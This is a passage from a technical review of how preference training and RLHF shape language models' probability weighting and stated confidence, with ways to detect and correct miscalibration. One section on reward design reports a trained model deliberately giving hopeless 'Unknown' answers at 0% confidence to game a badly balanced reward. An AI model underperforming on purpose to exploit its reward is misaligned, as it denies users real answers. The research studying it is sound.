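| 7B Think, stated chances | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 32B Think, stated chances | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 7B Instruct, lists of payoffs | 1.26 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| 7B Think, lists of payoffs | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 32B Think, lists of payoffs | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.07 |

Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning. γ hardly changed with stated chances. With lists of payoffs, γ fell during DPO in all three models, in the direction of the human curve, but the intervals are too wide to support a conclusion. The Instruct model's interval was 0.63 to 5.88 before DPO and 0.75 to 3.52 after it.

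Decisiveness changed more clearly. With lists of payoffs, β for gains rose during DPO from 1.4 to 2.9 in the Instruct model, from 22 to 1,000 in the smaller Think model and from 418 to 1,000 in the larger one, where 1,000 is the highest value the fit allowed. This is consistent with preference training sharpening a model's choice between answers without changing how it weights probabilities, but the models could also have become better at reading the lists.

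The test has serious limits as evidence about human preferences. It did not include a base model, so it cannot show what supervised fine-tuning changed. The Think models already followed expected value almost perfectly after supervised fine-tuning when the probabilities were stated, so DPO had little to change. The preference pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 also came from language models rather than people.

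Ge and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of the difference between the two versions. The supervised Instruct model began as a copy of the supervised Think model, which followed expected value. Further fine-tuning on conversational examples was enough to make the copy depart from expected value often.

### Pretraining or tuning?

In an example of the certainty effect, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In both choices, the $4,000 option is four-fifths as likely to pay out as the $3,000 option and has the higher expected value. Prelec derived a weighting curve from switches of this kind, and the 1992 curve also predicts them. At γ = 0.61, the 1992 curve gives 80% a weight of 61% and certainty a weight of 100%, but it gives 20% and 25% similar weights of 26% and 29%.

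In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) scored the switch as the share of choices for the $3,000 type of option when it was certain minus the share when it was not. A score of 1 is the strongest possible certainty effect, and 0 means there is no effect.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned | With RLHF as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | – |
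| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | – |

The jump from 0.24 for text-davinci-002 to 0.67 for text-davinci-003 is the best evidence that human feedback makes language models treat probabilities more as people do. However, OpenAI did not publish all the differences between the two models. The effect also did not keep growing with later models. When the prompt included one example of the format, GPT-4 scored 0.20, compared with 0.43 for text-davinci-003.

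A base model can also score zero without weighing the options. If it always picks the last one regardless of the amounts, as GPT-3 nearly did in a related test, certainty makes no difference to its choices. Itzhak and colleagues tried to help the base models by showing them a few unrelated questions in the right format. Most scores stayed low, but base Mistral's rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of its tuned version. Tuning may therefore have revealed a tendency that Mistral already had.

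Three of the same researchers later tested this idea directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. The biases grouped mainly by base model rather than by instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data were not their main source. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, tuned on two shared datasets, showed the same grouping.

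Instruction tuning moved the two families' certainty effects in opposite directions. It raised T5's from 0.09 to 0.17, as in the earlier study, but lowered OLMo's from 0.00 to −0.13, the reverse of the human effect. Most models kept their family's direction even when trained on the other family's data. So instruction tuning doesn't make every model more like people, and the base model influences the direction of the change.

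Both papers can be right, because a base model can have a tendency that appears only after tuning. But the evidence for pretraining is not overwhelming. The groups scored only 0.10 for separation, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and just one of the 32 biases concerns probability weighting. The experiment also stopped at instruction tuning, and nobody has repeated the swap with preference data, so it is still unclear whether RLHF caused the jump in OpenAI's models.

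### Risk aversion is a different change

Training on human values can change a model's choices between gambles without changing how it weights probabilities. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a Mistral model on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, drawn from a set of about 180. Before this training, the model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. Afterwards, 98% of its answers were "risk-averse", and it invested less in risky assets. A later version of the paper, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), covers 50 models. In five that the researchers fine-tuned, a 10% rise in ethics scores lowered the appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and telling a model to be bolder did not undo the caution.

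A person can be risk-averse and still use the exact probabilities. Someone who values a second $1,000 less than the first will refuse many fair gambles, whether the chance of winning is 5% or 95%. The inverse-S curve would instead make the 5% chance more attractive, so a test needs both low and high probabilities to distinguish risk aversion from probability weighting.

The tests in the 2025 version have little power to detect compression of probabilities. In one, the model decides how much of $10 to stake on a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. The 1992 curve for gains gives a 33% chance a weight of 33%, so this test can barely detect whether a model follows that curve. Another test uses only 50% chances. The results therefore support a link between this kind of training and caution, but they don't show compression.

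### Reading probability words

When a question uses "unlikely" instead of "20%", a model has to interpret the phrase before it can weigh the probability. Wang and colleagues measured this interpretation by offering a choice between a stated chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95%, and a chance described only by a phrase, such as "likely to win $100". They looked for the stated chance at which the model picked each option half the time. Because both options offer the same prize, a weighting curve that rises with probability doesn't change which one is better, so it doesn't affect this measure. The human figures come from a 2024 study by Catarina Belem and colleagues.

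| Phrase | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 88% | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 56% | 68% | over 95% | 71% | 61% |
| Likely | 80% | 42% | 58% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | 36% | 52% | 55% | under 5% | under 5% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 35% | 48% | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |
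| Unlikely | 25% | 33% | 38% | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |
| Very unlikely | 10% | 31% | 29% | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |

Wang and colleagues describe the models' readings of probability phrases as approximately aligned with human judgments. The models mostly order the phrases correctly, but the values they assign are often wrong, and Qwen2.5 7B treated "likely" as worse than "highly unlikely". Llama compresses the scale. People put "highly unlikely" and "highly likely" at 10% and 90%, while Llama's figures are 33% and 56%, a log-odds slope of about 0.2. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show no such compression at the low end, since they rank a stated 5% chance above an "uncertain" one.

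A dislike of vagueness could explain much of that. People often avoid bets with unknown odds, and a model that does the same will accept a lower stated chance to avoid a bet described by a phrase, however it interprets the phrase. This would lower the figures for nearly every phrase, which is the main pattern in the table for GPT-5 mini and Gemini. The human figures do not include this effect because they are interpretations of the phrases rather than switching points in a lottery.

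Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers in the original lotteries with phrases, and γ shifted in all five open models they tested. Some of the shift comes from phrases that match the numbers poorly. For Qwen2.5 32B, they replaced 10% with "somewhat likely", which means 32% by the model's own estimate, after scaling the chances in the lottery to add up to 100%. The match was much closer for Qwen2.5 14B, where the phrases for 10% and 30% mean 11% and 32%. Its γ still rose from 0.90 to 1.74 when phrases replaced the numbers in both options, although the formula had described its choices badly even before the numbers were replaced.

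## How can a human-like distortion be detected?

Ge and colleagues compared copies of Olmo 3 from before and after DPO on gambles, but a model can use given probabilities correctly and still distort the ones it states. In a direct test, researchers would ask two copies of one model, saved just before and just after preference training, how likely the same events are, then compare the answers with what happened. Suitable copies of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are public, and Xia and colleagues have already collected stated confidence from both models at each stage of training.

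The answers of each copy go into a logistic regression, which finds the line that best predicts the outcomes:

log-odds of the event = b × stated log-odds + a

For a well-calibrated copy, b is 1 and a is 0. If b is above 1, the events are more predictable than the statements suggest, which indicates compression. If b is below 1, the statements are too extreme. A positive a means the statements are too low overall, and a negative a means they are too high.

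*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan et al., 2026) used this regression to measure how training changed people's probability estimates. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that each white blood cell in a series was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. At first b averaged about 0.28, so their estimates were far too extreme, the opposite of the inverse-S curve. The novices then practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original, cautious probabilities; another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly near 0% or 100%; and the rest saw only its classifications. In a later test without the classifier, b had risen to 0.55 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and had hardly changed in the others.

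The comparison groups make this result convincing. All three had the same practice with the same classifier, and accuracy rose by about three points in each, so neither practice nor skill explains the difference. A study of preference training would need similar comparison groups.

### An invented example

Suppose a model gives probabilities for 1,000 events, 200 in each row of the table below, and is perfectly calibrated before preference training. The last three columns show different ways the training might change those probabilities. All the figures are invented.

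| Share that happened | Before | After compression | After extremisation | After an upward shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 12.5% | 0.04% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| 98% | 98% | 87.5% | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Fitted b | 1 | 2 | ½ | 1 |
| Fitted a | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

Compression has halved the log-odds in the third column, yet b is 2. The regression works backwards, from the statement to the event, so it has to double what the distortion halved. If the stated log-odds are exactly s times the true ones plus a constant c, then

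b = 1/s and a = −c/s

If a model acquired the median curve of Gonzalez and Wu, which has a slope of 0.44 and c = ln 0.77, b would therefore be about 2.3 and a would be about 0.6.

Compression and the upward shift both turn 10% into 25%, so a test that covered only unlikely events could not distinguish them. Adding likely events would make the difference visible, because compression lowers 90% while the shift raises it.

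The earlier copy will rarely be perfectly calibrated. If both copies have the same information about the events, the training has multiplied the stated log-odds by the earlier b divided by the later b. For example, if b goes from 0.8 to 1.6, the training has halved the log-odds and turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one.

A change of this size is easy to detect. With 200 events in each row, the standard error of b is about 0.06 before training and 0.12 after compression.

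### What common measures miss

In the invented example, ECE is 0.10 after either compression or the upward shift, although the two distortions move the high probabilities in opposite directions. Average confidence minus average accuracy, another common measure, reveals the shift but is zero for compression, because the errors at the two ends cancel.

ECE has a further problem when models report only a few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers, so most of ECE's bins were nearly or completely empty.

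Multiple-choice tests usually score only the confidence in the chosen answer. With four options, that confidence is at least 25%, so these tests don't cover the very unlikely events that people overweight. The rescaled probabilities of the rejected options can't be used instead, because they are not separate judgments. Detecting a human-like distortion therefore requires asking the model about unlikely events one at a time.

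### How many events?

Measuring the overall slope takes a few hundred events, but checking the ends of the scale takes far more. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 2% to events that actually happen 1% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 1,300 such events. About 13 of them should happen, compared with about 26 if the model were right. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 13,000 events, while telling 10% from 20% takes only about 110.

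A distortion as large as the human one would be easier to detect. The 1992 curve for gains gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5%, and about 140 events are enough to tell those two rates apart. These figures assume that the events are independent. A hundred forecasts about share prices in the same week can all be wrong together, so they provide far less evidence than a hundred independent forecasts.

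Both copies of the model should answer the same questions. Murphy found in his forecasting tests that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and comparing two systems on the same questions removes most of that variation.

### Errors that resemble the human curve

Random error can look like either distortion, depending on how researchers arrange the data. Suppose an event has a known chance of 2%, and a model is equally likely to overstate or understate the odds by a factor of seven. Its stated probability will be 12.5% half the time and 0.3% the other half. These errors cancel in log-odds, but the average stated probability is 6.4%. For an event with a 98% chance, the average is 93.6%. A graph of average stated probabilities against true chances would therefore look like the inverse-S curve, even though the model has no bias in either direction.

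Grouping the events by the model's stated probability gives the opposite impression, because some stated probabilities are extreme only by chance. Events that this model puts at 0.3% happen 2% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that the same human judgments can appear underconfident or overconfident depending on how they are grouped.

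The regression of outcomes on statements groups events by the model's stated probability, so noise in those probabilities lowers b. If the noise in the log-odds is as large as the real differences between events, an unbiased model will have a b of about ½ or slightly less. Tuning tends to make a model's answers less varied, and if it also made the stated probabilities less noisy, b would rise. A comparison of checkpoints could then mistake the reduced noise for compression of the probabilities.

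Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question several times in different words and averaging the log-odds. The spread of the answers also gives an estimate of the remaining noise. Averaging the percentages instead would pull the result toward the middle, as it does with forecasts.

The shape of the curve near its ends can also help identify a human-like distortion. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, point out that errors caused only by the limits of a scale are greatest near those limits, whereas the human distortion disappears at 0% and 100%. In data from 86 people who judged the share of coloured dots in a display, an account based on the limits of the scale fitted worse than one in which people also distinguish probabilities more finely near 0% and 100%. Showing the same pattern in a model would require many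 events with probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

Rounding matters most near 0% and 100%. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, 91% of the confidence reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. A model that uses only multiples of 5% and avoids zero will report a 1% chance as 5%, close to the 5.5% weight it has on the human curve. Likewise, the model will report a 99% chance as 95% if it also avoids 100%.

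If the model rounds to 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite and the regression fails. Researchers then have to substitute another number. Replacing 0% with 0.5% gives log-odds of −5.3, while replacing it with 0.01% gives −9.2. Reporting b for several substitutes would show how much the result depends on this choice. Asking for the expected number of cases in 10,000 might also produce finer distinctions, but changing the scale does not always help. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of their scale from 0 to 60, the models still gave numbers near the top.

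When each copy rates its own answers, a rise in accuracy can also look like compression. If both copies always say 70% but accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the result is the same as if training had multiplied the log-odds by 0.61. Having both copies rate the same claims, written by someone else, avoids this because the outcomes are then the same for both. Giving both the same background articles also reduces differences in what they know.

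### Known chances and totals

Researchers don't have to wait for outcomes or collect thousands of cases when they can calculate the true chance. The model should have to work out that chance, because a question that states it would test only whether the model can repeat it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used problems about tests such as medical screening. In one version, the test detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. If 1%, 10% or 30% of people have the condition, the chance that someone with a positive result has it is 8%, 50% or 79%. A positive result always multiplies the odds by nine, so plotting the log-odds of the correct answers against those of the starting rate gives a slope of 1. A lower slope for the model's answers would show that the model responds too weakly to the starting rate.

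A model can get such sums right and still hedge when it forecasts an election. Jhang found that even models with near-perfect arithmetic were swayed by context. Asking models to attach weights to their several estimates raised the average error on these problems by 2.75 percentage points, so researchers should ask both copies in exactly the same way.

LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, requires more judgment. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability. On average, the 11 models overestimated the probability for the narrowest range, giving 34% when the true figure was just under 10%, and underestimated it for the widest, giving 80.5% when the true figure was 92%.

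These averages imply a log-odds slope of 0.44, the same as Gonzalez and Wu's median for people. But they combine two kinds of model. The five reasoning models stated probabilities close to the true ones, with an average correlation of 0.94. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed as the task became harder. Combining slopes near 1 with slopes near 0 can give a human-like slope that few of the individual models have. Michael and colleagues tested only tuned models, so LifeEval does not yet show whether preference training caused the compression. Running it on copies of the models from before and after that training would be an easy way to find out.

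Comparing a model's answers to related questions can reveal a distortion without data on outcomes or known chances. Compression inflates the total probability for a large set of outcomes but keeps the total for an event and its opposite at 100%. GPT-5.1's forecasts roughly showed this pattern. An upward shift inflates both totals. In the invented example, a 10% event and its opposite add up to 121% after the shift. The questions should go in separate conversations because a model given them together can make its answers consistent.

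### Separating human taste from the training method

If b changes during preference training, the human judgments might not be responsible. The training method could have the same effect with any data, and so could further training in general. Starting from the same copy, researchers could compare:

- DPO on pairs that people had ranked
- DPO on pairs in which an answer key decided which answer was better
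- supervised fine-tuning on the answers that people preferred.

If only the first DPO version changed b, the rankings would be the likely cause, but if both versions changed it equally, the likely cause would be DPO itself.

Xie and colleagues have already trained a model with DPO on an answer key. The preferred answers were the correct labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or, for two of the tasks, an empty answer. Their results show how DPO affects confidence when the data contain no human preferences, but they had no comparison model trained on human rankings.

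Reward models can be tested directly, without training an assistant. Leng and colleagues compared very high and very low confidence scores for whole answers. In a finer test, the reward model would score copies of one answer about an event with a known 2% chance. The copies would differ only in the probability they state, such as 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. The test would then be repeated for an event with a 98% chance, using probabilities near 98%. If the highest scores went to 5% and 95%, training with the reward model would encourage compression. If they went to 0% and 100%, it would encourage extremisation, and if they always went to the largest number, it would encourage an upward shift.

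A reward model might also give "5%" a higher score just because it is a common number. To allow for this, the test should include events that really have a 5% chance, and measure how much better "5%" scores for those events than for events where it is wrong.

### The nearest existing studies

Four searches of arXiv found no study that fitted a weighting curve to stated probabilities before and after preference training, though one may exist in journals or on other websites, which the searches did not cover. Huang and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through every stage, but measured token probabilities rather than stated ones. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a slope of 1.16 to the probabilities that models gave after seeing new evidence, which suggests they reacted to it slightly too strongly. But this figure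 pools the models and does not show what tuning changed.

The closest experiment is by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They simulated a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it should not touch. Each push could end in one of 12 ways, and they ran it under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction, to get the exact probability of each outcome. They first trained a small Qwen model on these probabilities until its estimates of accident risk were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

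The model then learned from comparisons in which a program picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened. Training used the formula that usually turns human choices into reward scores. This moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. In one case, the model's estimate of the risk rose from close to the true 20% to 37%.

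To see why, suppose a cube lands on the left or the right equally often, and never in the middle. Whichever side it lands on, "middle" is closer to the truth than the opposite side but further from it than the correct side. Each outcome therefore wins half its comparisons, and the formula gives all three a probability of one third.

Three control versions of the model put at most 1.4 points on outcomes that never occurred. The first was trained on the same comparisons, but with a formula that accounted for the program's rule. The second was trained on the outcomes themselves, and the third on outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions. The distortion therefore came from the original formula, not from further training or errors in the comparisons.

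The experiment shows that training on comparisons can raise low probabilities even when the judge is always truthful. This resembles the lower half of the human curve, but the experiment involved no people. Shi and colleagues read the model's token probabilities for the 12 outcomes instead of asking it to write a number. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

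*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest comparison with people's stated confidence. In a 2008 study by Don Moore and Paul Healy, people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions at school, college and expert level. The models showed a similar pattern, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. When GPT-4o answered and rated its answers in the usual way, its accuracy was 95% on school biology and 35% on expert chemistry, but its average confidence on the chemistry questions was still about 84%.

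GPT-4o's distortion resembles the human weighting curve only in being too flat. The model raised low probabilities a lot but left high ones almost unchanged, whereas the human curve also lowers high ones. Michael and colleagues also argue that the difficulty pattern can arise without psychological bias, in people or in models. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones.

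The results also depended on how a model was asked for its confidence, and the same model could look very overconfident or somewhat underconfident on similar questions. When GPT-4o answered hard factual questions and rated each answer, its average confidence was 87% and its accuracy 31%. When it first estimated how many questions in a set it could answer, without answering them, its confidence was 25% and its accuracy 36%. (The paper gives an ECE of 0.06 for the second method, which is impossible with those averages, so at least one figure is wrong.) All three models had already been through preference training. Outsiders could repeat the comparison on a version without that training only for Llama-3-70B, because the other two models have no public base version.

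## How can the distortion be corrected?

Developers can correct stated probabilities without knowing what distorted them. The regression that detects a distortion also gives a correction, which is to multiply the stated log-odds by b and add a. Developers can apply a formula like this to a finished model's answers or change the training so that the model states better probabilities.

### Corrections after training

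The three standard corrections all need a set of stated probabilities with known outcomes. Temperature scaling can repair only a wrong slope, and Platt scaling can also remove an upward or downward shift. Isotonic regression can also repair a distortion that differs between the middle and the ends of the scale.

A few hundred events are enough to estimate a slope, but more flexible curves need more data. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that isotonic regression did at least as well as Platt scaling given about 1,000 examples or more, but tended to overfit with fewer. Flexibility has a clear advantage for models that tend to give round numbers. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so no temperature can lower it, but isotonic regression can replace it with 93% if 93% of such claims turn out to be true.

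No correction of this kind can separate answers that received the same number. If a model writes "90%" beside every answer, the best correction is to replace 90% with the model's overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues add that temperature scaling can't make a model more accurate, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, and that it needs labelled examples for each task.

The most serious limitation is that the correction needs examples from each task. Suppose a model compresses its forecasts of events with a slope of ½ but exaggerates its confidence in quiz answers with a slope of 2. Doubling the log-odds corrects the forecasts, and halving them corrects the quiz answers. The last column shows the result of fitting the correction on forecasts and applying it to the quiz.

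| True chance | Stated in forecasts | Forecasts, doubled | Stated in quiz | Quiz, halved | Quiz, doubled by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% | 70% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 98.8% | 90% | 99.98% |

If the two rows are equally common, the wrong correction nearly triples the avoidable part of the quiz's Brier score, from 0.014 to 0.041. In the bottom row, the model's confidence would imply about one wrong answer in 6,500, when the actual rate is one in ten.

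Corrections lose much of their value on new tasks. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to predict whether the first model's answers were right, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. On further HotpotQA questions, the second model's estimates had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.37 for the first model's stated confidence. On six other question sets, the estimates had an average ECE of 0.24, which was better than the first model's 0.46 but still far from calibrated.

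Letting the constants vary between types of question can help a little. In Murphy's preliminary tests of Kimi K2.5 without the market's forecast, ordinary Platt scaling raised the score by 1.48 points on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. A version with a separate offset for each source of questions raised it by 1.80 points.

### The cost to coherence

A formula that corrects each forecast separately can make related forecasts less consistent with each other. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect when they multiplied GPT-5.1's log-odds by √3. For each event and its opposite, they squared the difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%. The average squared difference rose by 61%, from 0.047 to 0.076.

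A pair of forecasts that adds up to 100% still does so after this correction, so the correction does harm only by widening gaps that already exist. If the model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, the correction raises the total from 110% to 117%. Near the ends of the scale it narrows the gap instead. Forecasts of 95% and 10% become 99.4% and 2.2%, which lowers the total from 105% to 101.6%. The rise in the average therefore suggests that much of GPT-5.1's inconsistency was in forecasts near the middle of the scale. For larger sets of outcomes, the squared error fell by 5%, because extremising lowers the many small probabilities that had inflated the totals.

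Platt scaling can make the probabilities of an event and its opposite inconsistent, even if they originally added up to 100%. For example, lowering both log-odds by 0.5 turns 90% and 10% into 85% and 6%, which add up to only 91%. A developer can avoid this by correcting the forecast for the event and subtracting the result from 100% to get the forecast for its opposite, but someone then has to decide which of the two to correct.

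Yuan and colleagues also tried to make the forecasts consistent with each other. Moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all the contradictions and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. They did better by training a small language model on past outcomes to read related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise them all. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the squared error on opposites by 89%. Without the reasoning in the input, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. When they instead gave the model ten forecasts of the same event and none of related events, the improvement was still 8.9%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from reading the evidence, which a formula applied only to the forecast probability cannot do.

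### Rewards for honest probabilities

A scoring rule is called proper if, like the Brier score, it gives forecasters their best expected result for stating the probability they believe. If a claim is true with probability p and the model states q, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model cannot change the first term on the right by stating a different number. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

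*SanSi* (2026) trains a model to choose from a fixed set of options and explains that the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is highest on average when the model puts all its probability on one option. This reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities. Subtracting the probability of the chosen option from the reward fixes this. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Choosing A then earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 on average and choosing B earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so training moves probability from A to B until the split is 60 to 40.

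With this reward, ECE in three training runs was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 after supervised training, and accuracy changed by no more than a point. The gains are small, and reinforcement learning may be unnecessary here. As *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out, a developer who knows the right answers can train directly on a proper scoring rule, which has the same optimum and avoids sampling noise.

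### RLCR

Damani and colleagues applied the idea to the confidence that a model writes down. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The first term of the reward prevents a model from deliberately giving hopeless answers with 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p², so a better answer always has a higher expected reward.

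Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with either the ordinary correctness reward or RLCR. For HotpotQA, they removed some relevant paragraphs from many of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
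| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article from the researchers' university, describes RLCR as fixing overconfidence without any loss of accuracy. That is nearly right for these tests. The loss was larger when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty. ECE on mathematics fell to 0.08, but accuracy on the five other sets dropped to 43.8%.

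The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving the ordinarily trained model that instruction lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without its written analysis, the RLCR model still reached 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens.

RLCR succeeded on familiar questions, but the model's stated confidence was often incoherent on others. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence stated for each distinct answer. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other question sets. The model had not undergone preference training, so the experiment shows that RLCR can prevent overconfidence, but not that it can undo a distortion that preference training has already caused.

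### When the reward goes wrong

The two terms of the reward need careful balancing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different weights on the Brier term. The table shows its accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions and the expected reward for an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right.

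| Reward | Expected reward if honest | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier term | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier term only | p² − p | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the third row, an honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right has a negative expected reward, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. So the model gave up on many of the harder questions, and by the end of training it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The damage was hard to predict across datasets. Doubling the Brier term did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

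A proper reward can also penalise one kind of error more than another. The Brier term penalises a confidence that is ten points too high exactly as much as one that is ten points too low. Tan and colleagues built other rewards for which honesty is also optimal, but which penalise overstatement more than understatement, or the reverse. This asymmetry affects the trained model because real training never quite reaches the optimum. Models penalised more for overstatement tended to be less confident than models penalised more for understatement, and correctness-only training produced the most overconfidence. A developer could use such a reward to counteract a known distortion. Since these experiments began with tuned models, they also suggest that this training works on models that have already been through other stages.

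### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy from RLCR when they tried it on Qwen3-8B. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy was 40.0% with ordinary training and 32.8% with RLCR, a difference of only about two problems. Averaged over five mathematics tests, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.5%, while ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.139.

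The paper that introduces DCPO attributes the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration, since the changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence. DCPO therefore applies the reward for correctness only to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and a second reward only to the tokens of the stated confidence. Average accuracy was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128. On three programming tests, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

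The second reward in DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. The target blends the result of the current attempt with the success rate of several attempts at the same question. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If both parts of the blend count equally, the target is 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. The model minimises its average penalty by stating 85%, so the reward encourages extremisation. The low ECE suggests that this matters little in practice, at least with as much training as Ma and colleagues did. Squaring the difference would still remove the problem, because the model would then do best by stating the average target, 70%.

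Other recent methods define confidence differently. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning to a Brier-based reward. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports better calibration and accuracy at least equal to GRPO's on two mathematical models. But its method focuses on ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence, which does not ensure that the probabilities are accurate.

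### Label smoothing and merging

Two cheaper methods act on token probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss normally asks the model to give the next token in the example a probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target and spreads the difference evenly over all the tokens the model knows:

target = (1 − β) × original target + β/K

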